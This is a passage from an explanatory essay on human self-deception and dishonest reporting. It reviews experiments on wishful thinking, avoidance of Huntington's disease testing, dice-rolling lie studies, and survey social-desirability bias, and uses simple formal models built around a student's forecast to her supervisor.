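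Her answer had no effect on the shock, and she could win money by being right, so she did best to report what she saw. But if she could persuade herself she had seen the safe tilt, she would spend those seconds less afraid. A wishful thinker would make more mistakes when the dangerous pattern appeared and fewer when the safe one did. The researchers measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns. The dangerous tilt was left in some trials and right in others, so a general preference for one side could not produce this difference.

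The later experiments took place online and replaced the shocks with losses of money.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
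| 4 | 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 600 | Tilt of one patch | £0.50, as a loss or a missed gain | About 14 points for losses, −5 for gains |

Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. The effect was four times as large in the second experiment as in the first, and it is unclear why. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that a recruitment message mentioning electric shocks may have attracted people who don't much mind them.

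The answers are reports, so they could be wrong even if participants' beliefs hadn't changed. Some participants might have hoped that answering "safe" would keep them safe. At the end of experiments 2 to 4, the researchers asked what had determined the losses, and 81% correctly said that their own answers had played no part. The average effect was 8.3 points for these participants and 9.7 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Fear might also have made people worse at the task. If so, accuracy should have been higher in neutral trials, where there was no threat, but it was between the accuracy for safe and dangerous patterns, and hardly better than their average.

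A participant who has no idea what she saw might also choose the pleasant answer because she loses nothing by it. She would have no false belief, and the error would be entirely in r − b. The first experiment provides some evidence against this. Participants also stated their confidence, under a payment rule that made it best to do so truthfully. Someone who was only breaking a tie should have said 50%, but stated confidence shifted by about as much as accuracy did. The online experiments collected no confidence ratings, so tie-breaking could account for part of their larger effects.

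### What changed the size of the bias

Engelmann and colleagues derived their predictions from a model with the same form as b = p + g/(2c). The pleasure g depends on how anxious the person is, how likely the shock is and how much it would hurt. The cost c is half the prize for accuracy plus the mental effort of deceiving oneself, which they assume is greater when the pattern is clear. Wishful thinking should therefore decrease with clearer patterns and larger prizes, and increase with larger losses.

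The prediction about clarity held in all four experiments that tested it. With the electric shocks, the effect was about 2.5 points for easy and medium tilts and about 8 points for the hardest ones. Kunda's account predicts this too, since a blurred pattern leaves more room for a convenient interpretation.

The prediction about prizes mostly failed. If money were the only cost of a wrong belief, raising the prize from €1 to €20 should have cut the bias to a twentieth. It fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance. In the second experiment, the effect was 16.6 points with a £0.10 prize and 17.0 points with an £8 prize. Participants had noticed the money, since they took longer over the valuable trials and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate. Larger losses didn't have the predicted effect either. When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, average anxiety rose from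 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, while wishful thinking rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points.

People can't get much better at seeing a patch that lasts 150 milliseconds, but the fourth experiment gave participants up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so anyone who wanted the prize could count. Afterwards, 9% said they had always counted, 38% said sometimes and 53% said never. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking. Raising the prize from £0.05 to £10 reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted, but made no clear difference among those who never did.

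Engelmann and colleagues propose that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, and not at all beyond it. They conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by holding it. On this account, paying for accuracy reduces self-deception only if it leads someone to get better evidence. If so, the supervisor's £50 for a correct forecast would do little for a student who had no log to consult.

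This interpretation depends partly on a subgroup. Across all participants in the fourth experiment, the larger prize did not significantly reduce wishful thinking. Participants also chose whether to count, so those who counted when the prize was large may differ in other ways from those who never did. A better test would randomly assign some people to a version of the task in which counting is impossible. But several earlier studies that Engelmann and colleagues review also found that money had little effect. Simmons and Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions about their team, and the fans remained too optimistic. Zimmermann, however, found that incentives can reduce motivated biases in recall. That would make sense if remembering is like counting dots, where a person who tries harder can find more evidence.

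The stakes in these experiments were also modest. The researchers put the expected cost of wishful thinking in the second experiment at up to £0.87 on a dangerous pattern in a high-prize trial, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where they recruited. Brunnermeier and Parker could reply that people think carefully only when much more is at risk. But their theory implies that beliefs respond to costs at some level, and it seems reasonable to look for that response when the prize is 200 times as large.

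### Losses without gains

Hope had less effect than the theory suggests. In the fifth experiment, half the participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever one pattern appeared. The stakes were the same, and both groups could expect to finish the 32 trials with £8. The first group showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The second group leaned slightly towards pessimism and was about 5 points more accurate on patterns that brought them nothing than on patterns that paid.

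The simplified formula cannot account for this difference unless g depends on whether a person thinks of the same £0.50 as a loss or a gain. It may well, since people facing losses reported more anxiety and less excitement than people hoping for gains, and anxiety may be a stronger motive for comforting oneself. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the pessimism arose because some participants were hedging. A participant who answers "no gain" may at least collect the accuracy bonus if she misses the £0.50. In support of this, the pessimism was small and statistically insignificant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking.

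Earlier laboratory studies had mostly used gains, which may be why they disagreed. Mayraz found wishful thinking in unpublished work in 2011, but a later team found apparent pessimism instead. Coutts found wishful thinking in one task out of three. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that wishes affected people's predictions, but found no such effect on the probabilities or confidence they stated. A person can predict a win and still give accurate odds because a prediction has to name one outcome, so someone near 50% can choose the pleasant one without changing her estimate.

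The effect also varies between people. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, and a minority did the reverse. When Engelmann and colleagues split each person's trials in half, wishful thinking in the two halves correlated at about 0.5, so the differences between people aren't just noise. People who said they usually expect the worst tended to show less wishful thinking.

### Not taking the test for Huntington's disease

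Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, who live for years with a much worse fear than the eight-second ones in the laboratory. Huntington's is an incurable degenerative disorder of the nervous system that begins at around 40 and leads to death about twenty years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the altered gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, people have been able to learn for certain from a blood test whether they carry it. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and the full price may be double that.

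The researchers used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Over about ten years, around 7% took it. Participants regularly estimated their chance of carrying the gene, and a clinician examined them for signs of the disease. As those signs went from slight to unmistakable, the average estimate rose from about 40% to just over 50%. Among untested people whom the clinician was more than 99% sure had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

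People who were uncertain whether they carried the gene also mostly behaved like those who knew they didn't. Those who knew they carried it were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, and differed in how often they divorced, had children and made major financial changes. Even uncertain people with more than a 90% chance of carrying the gene showed some sign of a difference only in retirement.

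Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model in which a person makes one decision, whether to plan for illness or for health. Suppose that a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1 and a sick life with the right plans 0, that wrong plans lower either value by 0.5, and that anticipation counts 0.3 times as much as what actually happens. In their equations, this person believes that her risk is zero, and plans accordingly, until her true risk passes 72.5%. A test would take that belief away. At a true risk of 50%, the test is worth only 0.10 to her, compared with 0.25 to someone who felt nothing about the future, so a modest fee or some inconvenience could put her off.

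The value of the test still increases with her risk, because false plans become more likely to hurt her. This fits the data, since people with clearer signs of the disease were more likely to take the test. Money seems to have mattered less, as only 20% called the financial cost an important reason for not testing, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* also lists worries about the effect on children among people's reasons, which the model leaves out.

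The model fits the general pattern better than it fits the numbers. In this version of the model, a person with a 50% risk should believe she has none, but participants with few signs put their risk at about 40%. Those with the clearest signs put it at about 50%, which is consistent with the model, but according to the model they should then have started to plan for illness, and mostly they didn't. Oster and colleagues acknowledge that a rival model by Mayraz, in which people simply believe more strongly in what they want to be true, explains most of the same facts.

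Calling these people deceived is also questionable. The examiners never told them their findings, so a participant's own evidence did not warrant the examiner's 99%. Oster and colleagues allowed for this by adjusting the objective risk for the chance that a person hadn't noticed her own symptoms, and they still found optimism. But some participants may just have repeated the 50% they had heard since childhood. Evidence on whether they were equally slow to respond to good news, such as reaching sixty without a symptom, would help show whether a wish was involved.

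### Good news and bad news

In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported that people gave less weight to bad news than to good news about future life events, the asymmetry that *Forming beliefs* describes. Critics have argued that people with no wishes could produce the same data, because the effect of news depends on what a person believed before hearing it.

A student believes she has a 20% chance of finishing by June. She then receives a hint that is three times as likely if she will finish by then as if she won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, her odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, and her belief rises to about 43%. An equally strong hint in the other direction would lower her odds to 1 to 12 and her belief to about 8%. The good news moves her belief by 23 percentage points and the bad news would move it by only 12, although she updates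 correctly in both cases. Someone who started at 80% would show the opposite pattern. An experimenter who compares only the sizes of the changes could mistake either person for a motivated reasoner.

Experimenters can also easily misjudge which news is good. Suppose a non-smoker thinks that 30% of people get a certain disease and that her own risk is half of that, or 15%. She then learns that the true average is 20%. Because 20% is higher than her estimate for herself, an experimenter might treat it as bad news and expect her to raise that estimate. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so she correctly lowers her estimate to 10%, half the new average. The experimenter would record that she had received bad news and become more optimistic.

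Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that ordinary Bayesian updating could explain the evidence for optimistic learning about life events. In 2022, Burton and colleagues reported the same asymmetry in updating for life events that were neither good nor bad. Motivation can't easily explain this, since nobody has a reason to prefer one answer about a neutral event. The asymmetry alone therefore can't be evidence of bias about events people do care about, though such a bias may still exist.

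Studies of how people respond to news about themselves provide somewhat better evidence. Engelmann and colleagues cite two, by Eil and Rao in 2011 and Möbius and colleagues in 2022, as evidence that people deceive themselves to protect their self-image. They add that the asymmetry Möbius and colleagues found, in which people gave good news more weight than bad, departs from Bayes' rule, so differing prior beliefs don't explain it. However, it may reflect pride more than any pleasure in looking forward. Follow-up experiments have had mixed results, for which Engelmann and colleagues refer to a review in a 2022 article by Drobner. Barron found no asymmetry when the news concerned only the chance of winning money. Buser and colleagues gave the same people news about themselves in three different tasks and found that those who favoured good news in one task didn't reliably do so in the others.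 But each person completed only a few rounds, so the study could have missed a weak tendency.

It is therefore still unsettled whether people generally learn more from good news than from bad, and the answer seems to depend on what the news is about. An experimenter can exclude the Bayesian explanation by asking for people's beliefs before the news arrives, giving them hints of known reliability, and comparing each change in belief with what Bayes' rule requires. Engelmann and colleagues excluded it by changing which tilt was dangerous. A participant's prior beliefs about left and right could not explain why the same left-tilted patch became harder to recognise when it signalled a possible shock.

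Their first experiment also tested whether participants' beliefs fit Bayesian updating. A Bayesian can make more mistakes on dangerous patterns than on safe ones, for example by demanding stronger evidence before concluding that a pattern is dangerous, but her beliefs must still average out to the true rate. Dangerous patterns appeared in half of the trials, so her average belief that she had seen one should have been 50%. Participants averaged 48.57%, a small but statistically significant shortfall.

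Researchers can't randomly assign the gene for Huntington's disease, but they could describe a participant's symptoms and family history to strangers, who have no reason to prefer either answer, and ask them to estimate her risk. If the strangers said 90% and she said 50%, her inexperience in reading symptoms would be a poor explanation for the difference, since the strangers would be no more experienced than she was.

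## How money and approval change what people report

Suppose the student believes she has a 0.50 chance of finishing by June, and nothing her supervisor does will change that belief. She still has to decide what number to report. A higher number will please her supervisor more, but a number too far from the truth will hurt her.

A simple model lets her gain s for each unit of r, the probability she reports, and lose k times the squared error of that report. She doesn't yet know the error, because it depends on whether she finishes. If she finishes, the squared error is (1 − r)², and if she doesn't, it is r². Given her own belief, she expects it to be

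b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The term b(1 − b) comes from the uncertainty about June, and she can't reduce it by choosing a different r. She therefore maximises

s·r − k(r − b)² − k·b(1 − b)

The slope of this expression is s − 2k(r − b), which is zero when

r = b + s/(2k)

With b = 0.50, s = 0.3 and k = 0.5, she says 0.80, the number she gave in her supervisor's office. This gains her 0.24 in approval and loses her 0.17 on average, for a net gain of 0.07. An honest 0.50 would net her 0.025, and claiming to be certain would net her 0.05. If the formula gives a number above 1, she says 1. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for comforting beliefs, b = p + g/(2c), but here her belief doesn't change.

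Only the difference in reward between answers can distort what people report. If a supervisor is equally warm whatever the student says, s is zero and her warmth doesn't distort the student's report, however much the student enjoys it.

The k can stand for the student's discomfort at lying, for damage to her reputation, or for an explicit penalty, such as a deduction from her travel money in July that grows with the square of her error. The discomfort is immediate and depends on the gap between her report and her belief, while the penalty depends on the gap between her report and what happened. Both lead to the same report in this model, because on average the two squared gaps differ only by b(1 − b), which she can't change. If s were zero, the penalty alone would make honesty her best policy, which is the idea behind scoring rules. Neither the discomfort nor the penalty removes the 0.10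 by which her belief already exceeds the evidence, because she doesn't know about it.

### What the supervisor can work out

If the supervisor knows s and k, she can subtract 0.30 from the report and recover the student's belief. But suppose she has two kinds of student, one that adds 0.30 to please her and one that adds only 0.10. A report of 0.80 could then mean a belief of 0.50 or 0.70. If she thinks the two equally likely, her best guess is 0.60, which is wrong by 0.10 for either kind of student. If she subtracts the average exaggeration of 0.20 from every report, she also hurts honest students, because she marks a sincere 0.50 down to 0.30.

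Subtraction still fails at the top of the scale. If a student adds 0.30 and reports 1, we can tell only that her belief is at least 0.70. If s were 1 and k still 0.5, every student would report 1 whatever she believed.

So far, the student has gained from the words themselves. Often she gains from what the listener concludes. For example, her supervisor may be willing to recommend her for a job in July only if convinced that the thesis will be done. The supervisor's habit of discounting what students say then affects what the student benefits from saying.

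Economists call communication cheap talk when lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard model, shows that the speaker then reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Suppose the supervisor considers every belief from 0 to 1 equally likely and wants an accurate estimate, while the student wants that estimate to be 0.10 too high. Precise numbers can't be credible, because if the supervisor took "0.50" literally, a student at 0.40 would say it. But two vague statements can be credible: "unlikely" for beliefs below 0.30 and "likely" for those above. The supervisor responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A student at 0.30 wants an estimate of 0.40, which is 0.25 away from both, so either statement suits her equally well. A student at 0.20 wants an estimate of 0.30, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65,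 so she prefers "unlikely".

If the student wanted the estimate to be only 0.02 too high, she could credibly report which of up to five intervals the true value was in. If she wanted it to be at least 0.25 too high, nothing she said would be informative.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying to this model, such as the squared distance from the truth. Speakers then almost always claim more than the truth, but listeners know the speakers' incentives and allow for it, so they aren't systematically deceived. Speakers still have to exaggerate and bear the lying cost, because listeners would discount an honest statement too. When the truth is near the top of the scale, speakers run out of room to exaggerate, so they send the same few messages. Speakers exaggerate less when the lying cost is higher. Kartik's example is a stock analyst whose firm has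 an underwriting relationship with the company he is rating. His clients may expect him to be too favourable, so a sober recommendation can look unfavourable to them.

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested several theories of this kind in an experiment where senders could use free messages or burn money to make their messages more credible. Senders preferred the free messages and started burning money only when their interests moved further from the receiver's. Kartik's model fitted the data best. Both his model and Crawford and Sobel's assume that the listener knows the speaker's incentives, so neither helps a supervisor who can't tell how eager a given student is to please.

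### Dice that nobody else sees

To measure how much people exaggerate, an experimenter needs to know what they believe. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, avoided this problem by asking students in Zurich, who had just finished another experiment, to roll a die privately and report the first roll. A reported roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, worth about $0.80 each at the time, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. The students could roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so even the die left on the desk didn't reveal their first roll.

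Everyone knew what she had rolled, so a deliberate false report was entirely a matter of r − b. Nobody could say who had lied, but a fair die produces each number one time in six, and the reports of the 389 first-time participants looked quite different:

| Francs claimed | If everyone were honest | Actual reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% |
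| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% |

Presumably anyone who claimed nothing had rolled a 6. Honest people roll a 6 only one time in six, so if 6.4% claimed nothing, about 39% would have been honest whatever they rolled. Five francs was claimed by 35%, when 16.7% should have rolled a 5. After allowing for people who would have lied but happened to roll a 5, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that at most 22% would always claim the maximum. The extra claims of four francs must have come from people who lied but didn't claim the maximum.

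The report formula can't explain those fours. If everyone adds two francs, people who rolled a 2 claim four, but those who rolled a 4 claim five, so the share claiming four is still one in six. It can't rise above that even if people add different amounts, because anyone who exaggerates also exaggerates when she rolls a 4. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi showed that simple models of lying aversion fail in this way, and suggested that people claim four because it looks less like a lie. They asked 60 other students to guess what people had reported. Of the 41 who had never done the task, 61% didn't expect an excess of fours, so a four would not have looked suspicious to them.

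The formula also predicts that tripling the reward will triple the exaggeration, if k stays the same. When the researchers tripled the payoffs for 80 students, 32.5% claimed the maximum, compared with 39% of students with ordinary payoffs in the same sessions. The difference could be chance, but the predicted increase did not appear. Perhaps lying for more money feels worse by about enough to offset the extra reward, or perhaps what deters people from lying has little to do with the stakes.

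Two other changes made little difference. In one, whatever the student didn't claim went to another participant. In the other, students took coins from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box by the door, so that nobody could connect a claim with a person. In a version without the die, 34 students chose a payment from zero to five francs, and 29 took all five. Reluctance to take the full amount can therefore explain only a little of the restraint in the main experiment.

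Experience had a larger effect. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%.

Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a study by Pascual-Ezama and colleagues in which about 40% of participants were fully honest. Some of the others kept rolling a die until they got the result they wanted, although they could have lied without rolling again. Others rolled and then lied about the result, and about 15% made up a number without ever visiting the website where they were supposed to roll. The people who kept rolling were much like a student who asks one colleague after another about June until somebody says yes, except that they knew from the rules which roll counted.

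### Three-quarters of the money left behind

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used dice, coins and similar private draws. The data include 270,616 reports from 44,390 people in 47 countries. To compare different tasks and currencies, they rescaled the reports so that −1 is the lowest possible payment, 0 is what an honest group would earn on average, and +1 is the highest possible payment.

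The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the highest payment were $1 and honesty paid 50 cents on average, the average participant would receive about 62 cents.

Larger prizes hardly changed what people reported. The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar lowered the average report by 0.005 when Abeler and colleagues compared different studies and raised it by 0.003 when they compared treatments within a study. The $50 prizes came from *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017), in which a participant won the prize by reporting a 5 on a private roll. Reports were lower when people repeated the task, unlike in Zurich, where students who came back claimed more.

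An average over so many studies needs some caution. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, is a separate meta-analysis of 565 experiments that also covers games where one player can mislead another and tests that people mark themselves. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that even studies in which people toss a coin in private and report the result differ too much to combine meaningfully. Abeler and colleagues pooled many studies of that sort, so the objection also applies to their average. They put little emphasis on the exact figure themselves. But the average is well below +1 however the studies are weighted, because people stopped well short of the maximum in nearly all of them.

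Newer evidence supports this. In what the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) describes as the largest field experiment on honesty to date, over 34,500 participants in nine countries rolled dice and reported the results for cash. Leong Ching, one of the researchers, said she wasn't surprised that people were sometimes dishonest, but was surprised that they didn't lie as much as they could have.

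### Being honest and looking honest

Abeler and colleagues built mathematical models of many possible reasons why people leave the money. People may dislike lying itself, dislike being thought liars, or feel better about lying if others lie too. Eleven models could reproduce the general pattern of the 90 studies. One of them was a pure lying cost, with a different shape from the squared cost in the report formula. Someone who minds telling any lie, and minds a big one more, might report a roll of 2 as a 4 but report a real 4 truthfully because one more franc isn't worth a lie, which would produce the extra fours.

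To separate the models, the researchers ran new experiments with 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford. In one, each student drew a chip from an envelope and wrote down whether it was worth £4 or £10. Some envelopes contained 45 chips worth £4 and five worth £10, while others contained 20 worth £4 and 30 worth £10. The researchers chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each group could be expected to draw £4. In the group where £10 was rare, 80 people reported £4, which suggests that 39% of those who drew £4 lied. Where £10 was common, only 43 reported £4, which suggests that 67% lied.

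A dislike of lying can't alone explain this difference, since reporting a £4 chip as £10 is the same lie in both groups. But a claim of £10 is much easier to believe when most chips are worth £10, so a person who cares about looking honest has less to fear from making it.

In another experiment, the researchers changed what students expected other people to do by asking them to imagine that either few or many participants had claimed £10. Students who imagined few claims estimated, on average, that 41% of participants had really claimed £10, while those who imagined many estimated 62%. If people lie more readily when they think others are lying, the students who imagined many claims should have claimed £10 more often themselves. But 49% of them did, compared with 55% of the other group. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 15 percentage points, so it can't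 exclude a weak effect of other people's behaviour. However, a version of the conformity model that the researchers fitted to earlier data implied a change of 21 points, which is above that threshold.

The last test replaced the private draw with one on a computer, so the researchers could see what each student had drawn. They still didn't know who was sitting at which desk, and the students took their own coins from an envelope and left without meeting anyone. Reports were considerably lower than when the draw was private, and no student reported less than she had drawn.

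Only two models passed every test, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. In one, people care how likely it is, given their report, that they lied. In the other, they care what the report suggests about how averse they are to lying. The squared cost in the report formula belongs to the pure lying-cost family, which failed two tests. Kartik's model assumes the same kind of cost, and its success in de Haan and colleagues' experiment doesn't carry over to these tests, because receivers in that experiment could act on what they heard.

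Abeler and colleagues give a simple version of the first surviving model for a die that pays 1 to 6. A person who reports r receives

r − 3·(1 if she lied, 0 if not) − θ·(share of liars among those who report r)

where θ, the weight she puts on looking honest, lies anywhere from 0 to 12. Someone who rolled a 3 or higher has no reason to lie, since she could gain at most 3 and the lie itself costs 3. Most of those who lie claim a 6, with the result that about 37% of all the people claiming a 6 are lying, compared with 15% of those claiming a 5. A person who rolled a 1 and cares a moderate amount about suspicion therefore claims a 5. The model predicts that 27% of people will claim a 6, 20% a 5 and only 7% a 1, which is close to the average of the real experiments. The researchers chose the 3 and the 12 to make it fit, so it shows only that such a model can work.

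Strangely, reputation seems to matter even when nobody can attach a report to a name. The anonymous envelopes in Zurich made no clear difference, and the students in Nottingham lied less when the computer recorded their draw, even though the researchers had taken care not to know who they were. People may dislike the thought of somebody counting the coins and finding that someone at one desk had cheated, or they may not have entirely trusted the anonymity. Either way, the student's k depends on how believable her answer is and whether anyone could ever find out, as well as on her conscience.

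### When the reward is approval

Social desirability bias is survey researchers' term for the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. In the report formula, approval is another source of s, and whether it raises or lowers the report depends on who is listening. The student says 0.80 to a supervisor who hopes for June. Among friends who think it foolish to expect to finish on time, s might be −0.1, and she would say 0.40.

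Privacy can make people less honest about die rolls and more honest in surveys, because the reward for lying is money in the first case and approval in the second. A participant who lies about a die roll keeps the money whether or not anybody is watching, so privacy removes a reason to be honest and leaves the reward for lying in place. Someone who tells an interviewer that she is happy is rewarded by the interviewer's reaction. If she answers alone, she no longer fears looking like a liar, but she also loses most of the reward.

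In *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), the Pew Research Center randomly assigned members of an American survey panel to answer the same questions by telephone or online. Those who spoke to an interviewer were more likely to say they were very satisfied with their family life and social life. The amount of human contact can't be the only factor, though, because Dolan and Kavetsos found in *Happy Talk* (2016) that people in a large British survey reported higher well-being over the telephone than face to face.

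People who choose to answer online may be younger or lonelier than people who pick up the telephone, so the two groups might answer differently even if everyone were sincere. Random assignment should make the groups about equally happy, and a large difference in their answers must then come from the way they were asked.

But the difference doesn't show which group was telling the truth. Suppose that people who talk to an interviewer rate their lives at 7.8 out of 10 on average, and people who answer alone rate theirs at 7.4. In the terms of the report formula,

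7.8 = b + (push from the interviewer)

7.4 = b + (push when alone)

Subtracting one line from the other removes b and leaves 0.4, the difference between the two pushes. Several values for the average belief fit the data equally well. It could be 7.4, with the interviewer adding 0.4. It could be 7.0, if people also flatter themselves a little on a form that a stranger will read later, or 7.8, if people who are alone with a questionnaire take the opportunity to complain.

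The interviewer might also change the answer without making it insincere. A friendly conversation may make someone feel better about her life for ten minutes, and 7.8 may be what she believes while she is talking. Another person may think harder about the question when somebody is waiting for a reply. In these cases b itself has changed, and both groups could be sincere.

Researchers can check some survey answers against records. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008), Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau asked recent university graduates about their academic records and compared the answers with the university's files. Graduates who answered online admitted more embarrassing facts, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. It is reasonable to suspect that the same is true of happiness, so that the lower figure is nearer to what people believe.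 But this is an inference from a different kind of question, since there are no records to show how satisfied people are with their family lives.

Researchers can also hide the individual answer, as in the die experiments. In the randomised response method, which Warner proposed in 1965, a respondent spins a pointer that only she can see. Suppose it has a 70% chance of landing on "I am unhappy with my supervisor" and a 30% chance of landing on "I am not unhappy with my supervisor", and she says only whether the statement it landed on is true. Nobody can tell what a "yes" from her means. If 380 out of 1,000 students say yes, and u is the share who are unhappy, then

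0.38 = 0.7u + 0.3(1 − u)

so u is 0.20. This protects a student from a supervisor's displeasure, which should reduce s, but the estimate is right only if the students answer as the pointer directs. The die experiments give some reason for doubt, since many people there broke the rules when nobody could catch them. They had money to gain by it, however, and a student with a pointer has much less reason to cheat. A student who worries that any "yes" will look disloyal may still say "no" wherever the pointer lands.

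## How people come to believe what they argue for

In the report formula, the student's belief stays at 0.50 while she tells her supervisor 0.80. By April she has also told her parents and two friends that she will probably finish in June, and she may have begun to believe it. If her belief rises to 0.80, she becomes the sincere optimist, and her whole error is b − p.

There are two main theories of why arguing for a claim might change the speaker's own belief. One is that people come to believe what they argue for because believing it makes them more persuasive. The other is that people hear themselves make the claim and take that as evidence of what they think.

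### Believing a claim in order to sell it

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested the persuasion theory in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often deceive each other, those that can spot deception will do better. A deceiver then benefits from not knowing that she is deceiving anyone, because she can't give away what she doesn't know.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed this idea into a full theory. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and her story, which takes effort, and she may show signs of lying. Someone who believes the story avoids both problems, and others may punish her less if the truth comes out. People who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than is justified, which has social advantages.

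This theory predicts that people will become more confident when they expect to need to persuade someone, and that the extra confidence will help them do it. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both predictions in a Munich laboratory. Participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, who would play the employers, didn't yet know about the interviews. All participants then privately stated how likely they were to be in the top two, under a payment rule that made it best to answer truthfully. Because half of each group is in the top two, accurate beliefs would have averaged 50%.

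| Experiment | Participants | Average belief, no interview expected | Average belief, interview expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 288 | 57.8% | 62.0% | 4.2 points |
| Repeat | 400 | 54.4% | 60.8% | 6.4 points |

The original result was fragile, since leaving out one unusually modest participant made it statistically insignificant. The repeat gave a clearer result.

To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers varied it at random. Before the interviews, they showed each candidate a coloured ball that indicated whether she was in the top two and was right 75% of the time, so some candidates who had done badly received good news. In the interview, each candidate said only one sentence, giving her estimate of the chance that she was in the top two. When luck with the ball raised a candidate's private confidence by one percentage point, the employer's estimate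 of her rose by about 0.32 points (plausible range 0.07 to 0.57). Confidence still helped after the researchers controlled for the number the candidate stated, so employers seem to have responded to her manner too.

But the benefit was small. Expecting an interview raised people's confidence by 4 to 6 points, which, at 0.32 per point, would have raised an employer's estimate by only one or two points. Schwardmann and van der Weele also trained some employers to spot lies, but those employers met too few candidates who had received a misleading ball for the experiment to show whether alert listeners are harder to persuade.

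When the researchers repeated the study, they looked for other reasons why people might inflate their beliefs, including a wish to feel less guilty about lying. They found no evidence for this, but found suggestive evidence that people wanted to be more persuasive. If that is right, people may deceive themselves to persuade the listener even when they aren't trying to avoid guilt.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects, and also found that people who expected to persuade others searched for information in a way that brought them more flattering feedback. The rise in confidence was about a third as large as in the Munich study, relative to how much people's answers varied. Participants made their case in writing, where nobody could see them, so we would expect a smaller rise if self-deception mainly hides physical signs of lying. However, the two studies also differed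 in their tests and participants.

### Taking one's own word for it

*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a student much like the one in the supervisor's office. The doctoral student had almost nothing to show for six years' work, but she told friends over sherry that she would complete her dissertation within the year. One of them laughed and said she would never finish it, and she threw her sherry in his face.

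She may have been sincerely convinced, and treated her regular announcements as evidence in place of progress, by the logic "if it wasn't true, then why would I say it?" Or she may have known that her prospects were poor and made the announcement as a kind of ritual, which her friend spoiled. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that ordinary motivated reasoning doesn't explain the sherry, because a person whose reasoning has simply led her to a pleasant belief should be able to enjoy it and has no particular reason to be touchy.

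Their model has three levels of belief. Deep belief determines what the student does and says, but she can't observe it directly. Stated belief, r, is what she says. Experienced belief is what she infers about her deep belief after hearing herself speak, and it determines how she feels. The model therefore splits the single number b into deep belief and experienced belief, which can differ.

She chooses what to say by adding two things together:

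total value = value of the consequences + λ × value of the news about herself

She judges the consequences of her statement by her deep belief. The news is what the statement seems to reveal about that belief, and λ is how much she cares about the news. "I'll finish this year" is good news because it suggests that deep down she thinks she will. She attempts self-deception when the news leads her to say something she wouldn't have said for the consequences alone.

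Whether the attempt works depends on how she interprets her own words. If she doesn't realise that she wanted good news, she takes the statement at face value and feels reassured. If she fully understands her motive, she discounts the statement as she would a salesman's, but she may still keep making it. Saying "I'll finish" may not reassure her at all, but she would fully believe "I won't finish", because nobody says that to cheer herself up. So she has to keep saying that she will finish to avoid convincing herself that she won't.

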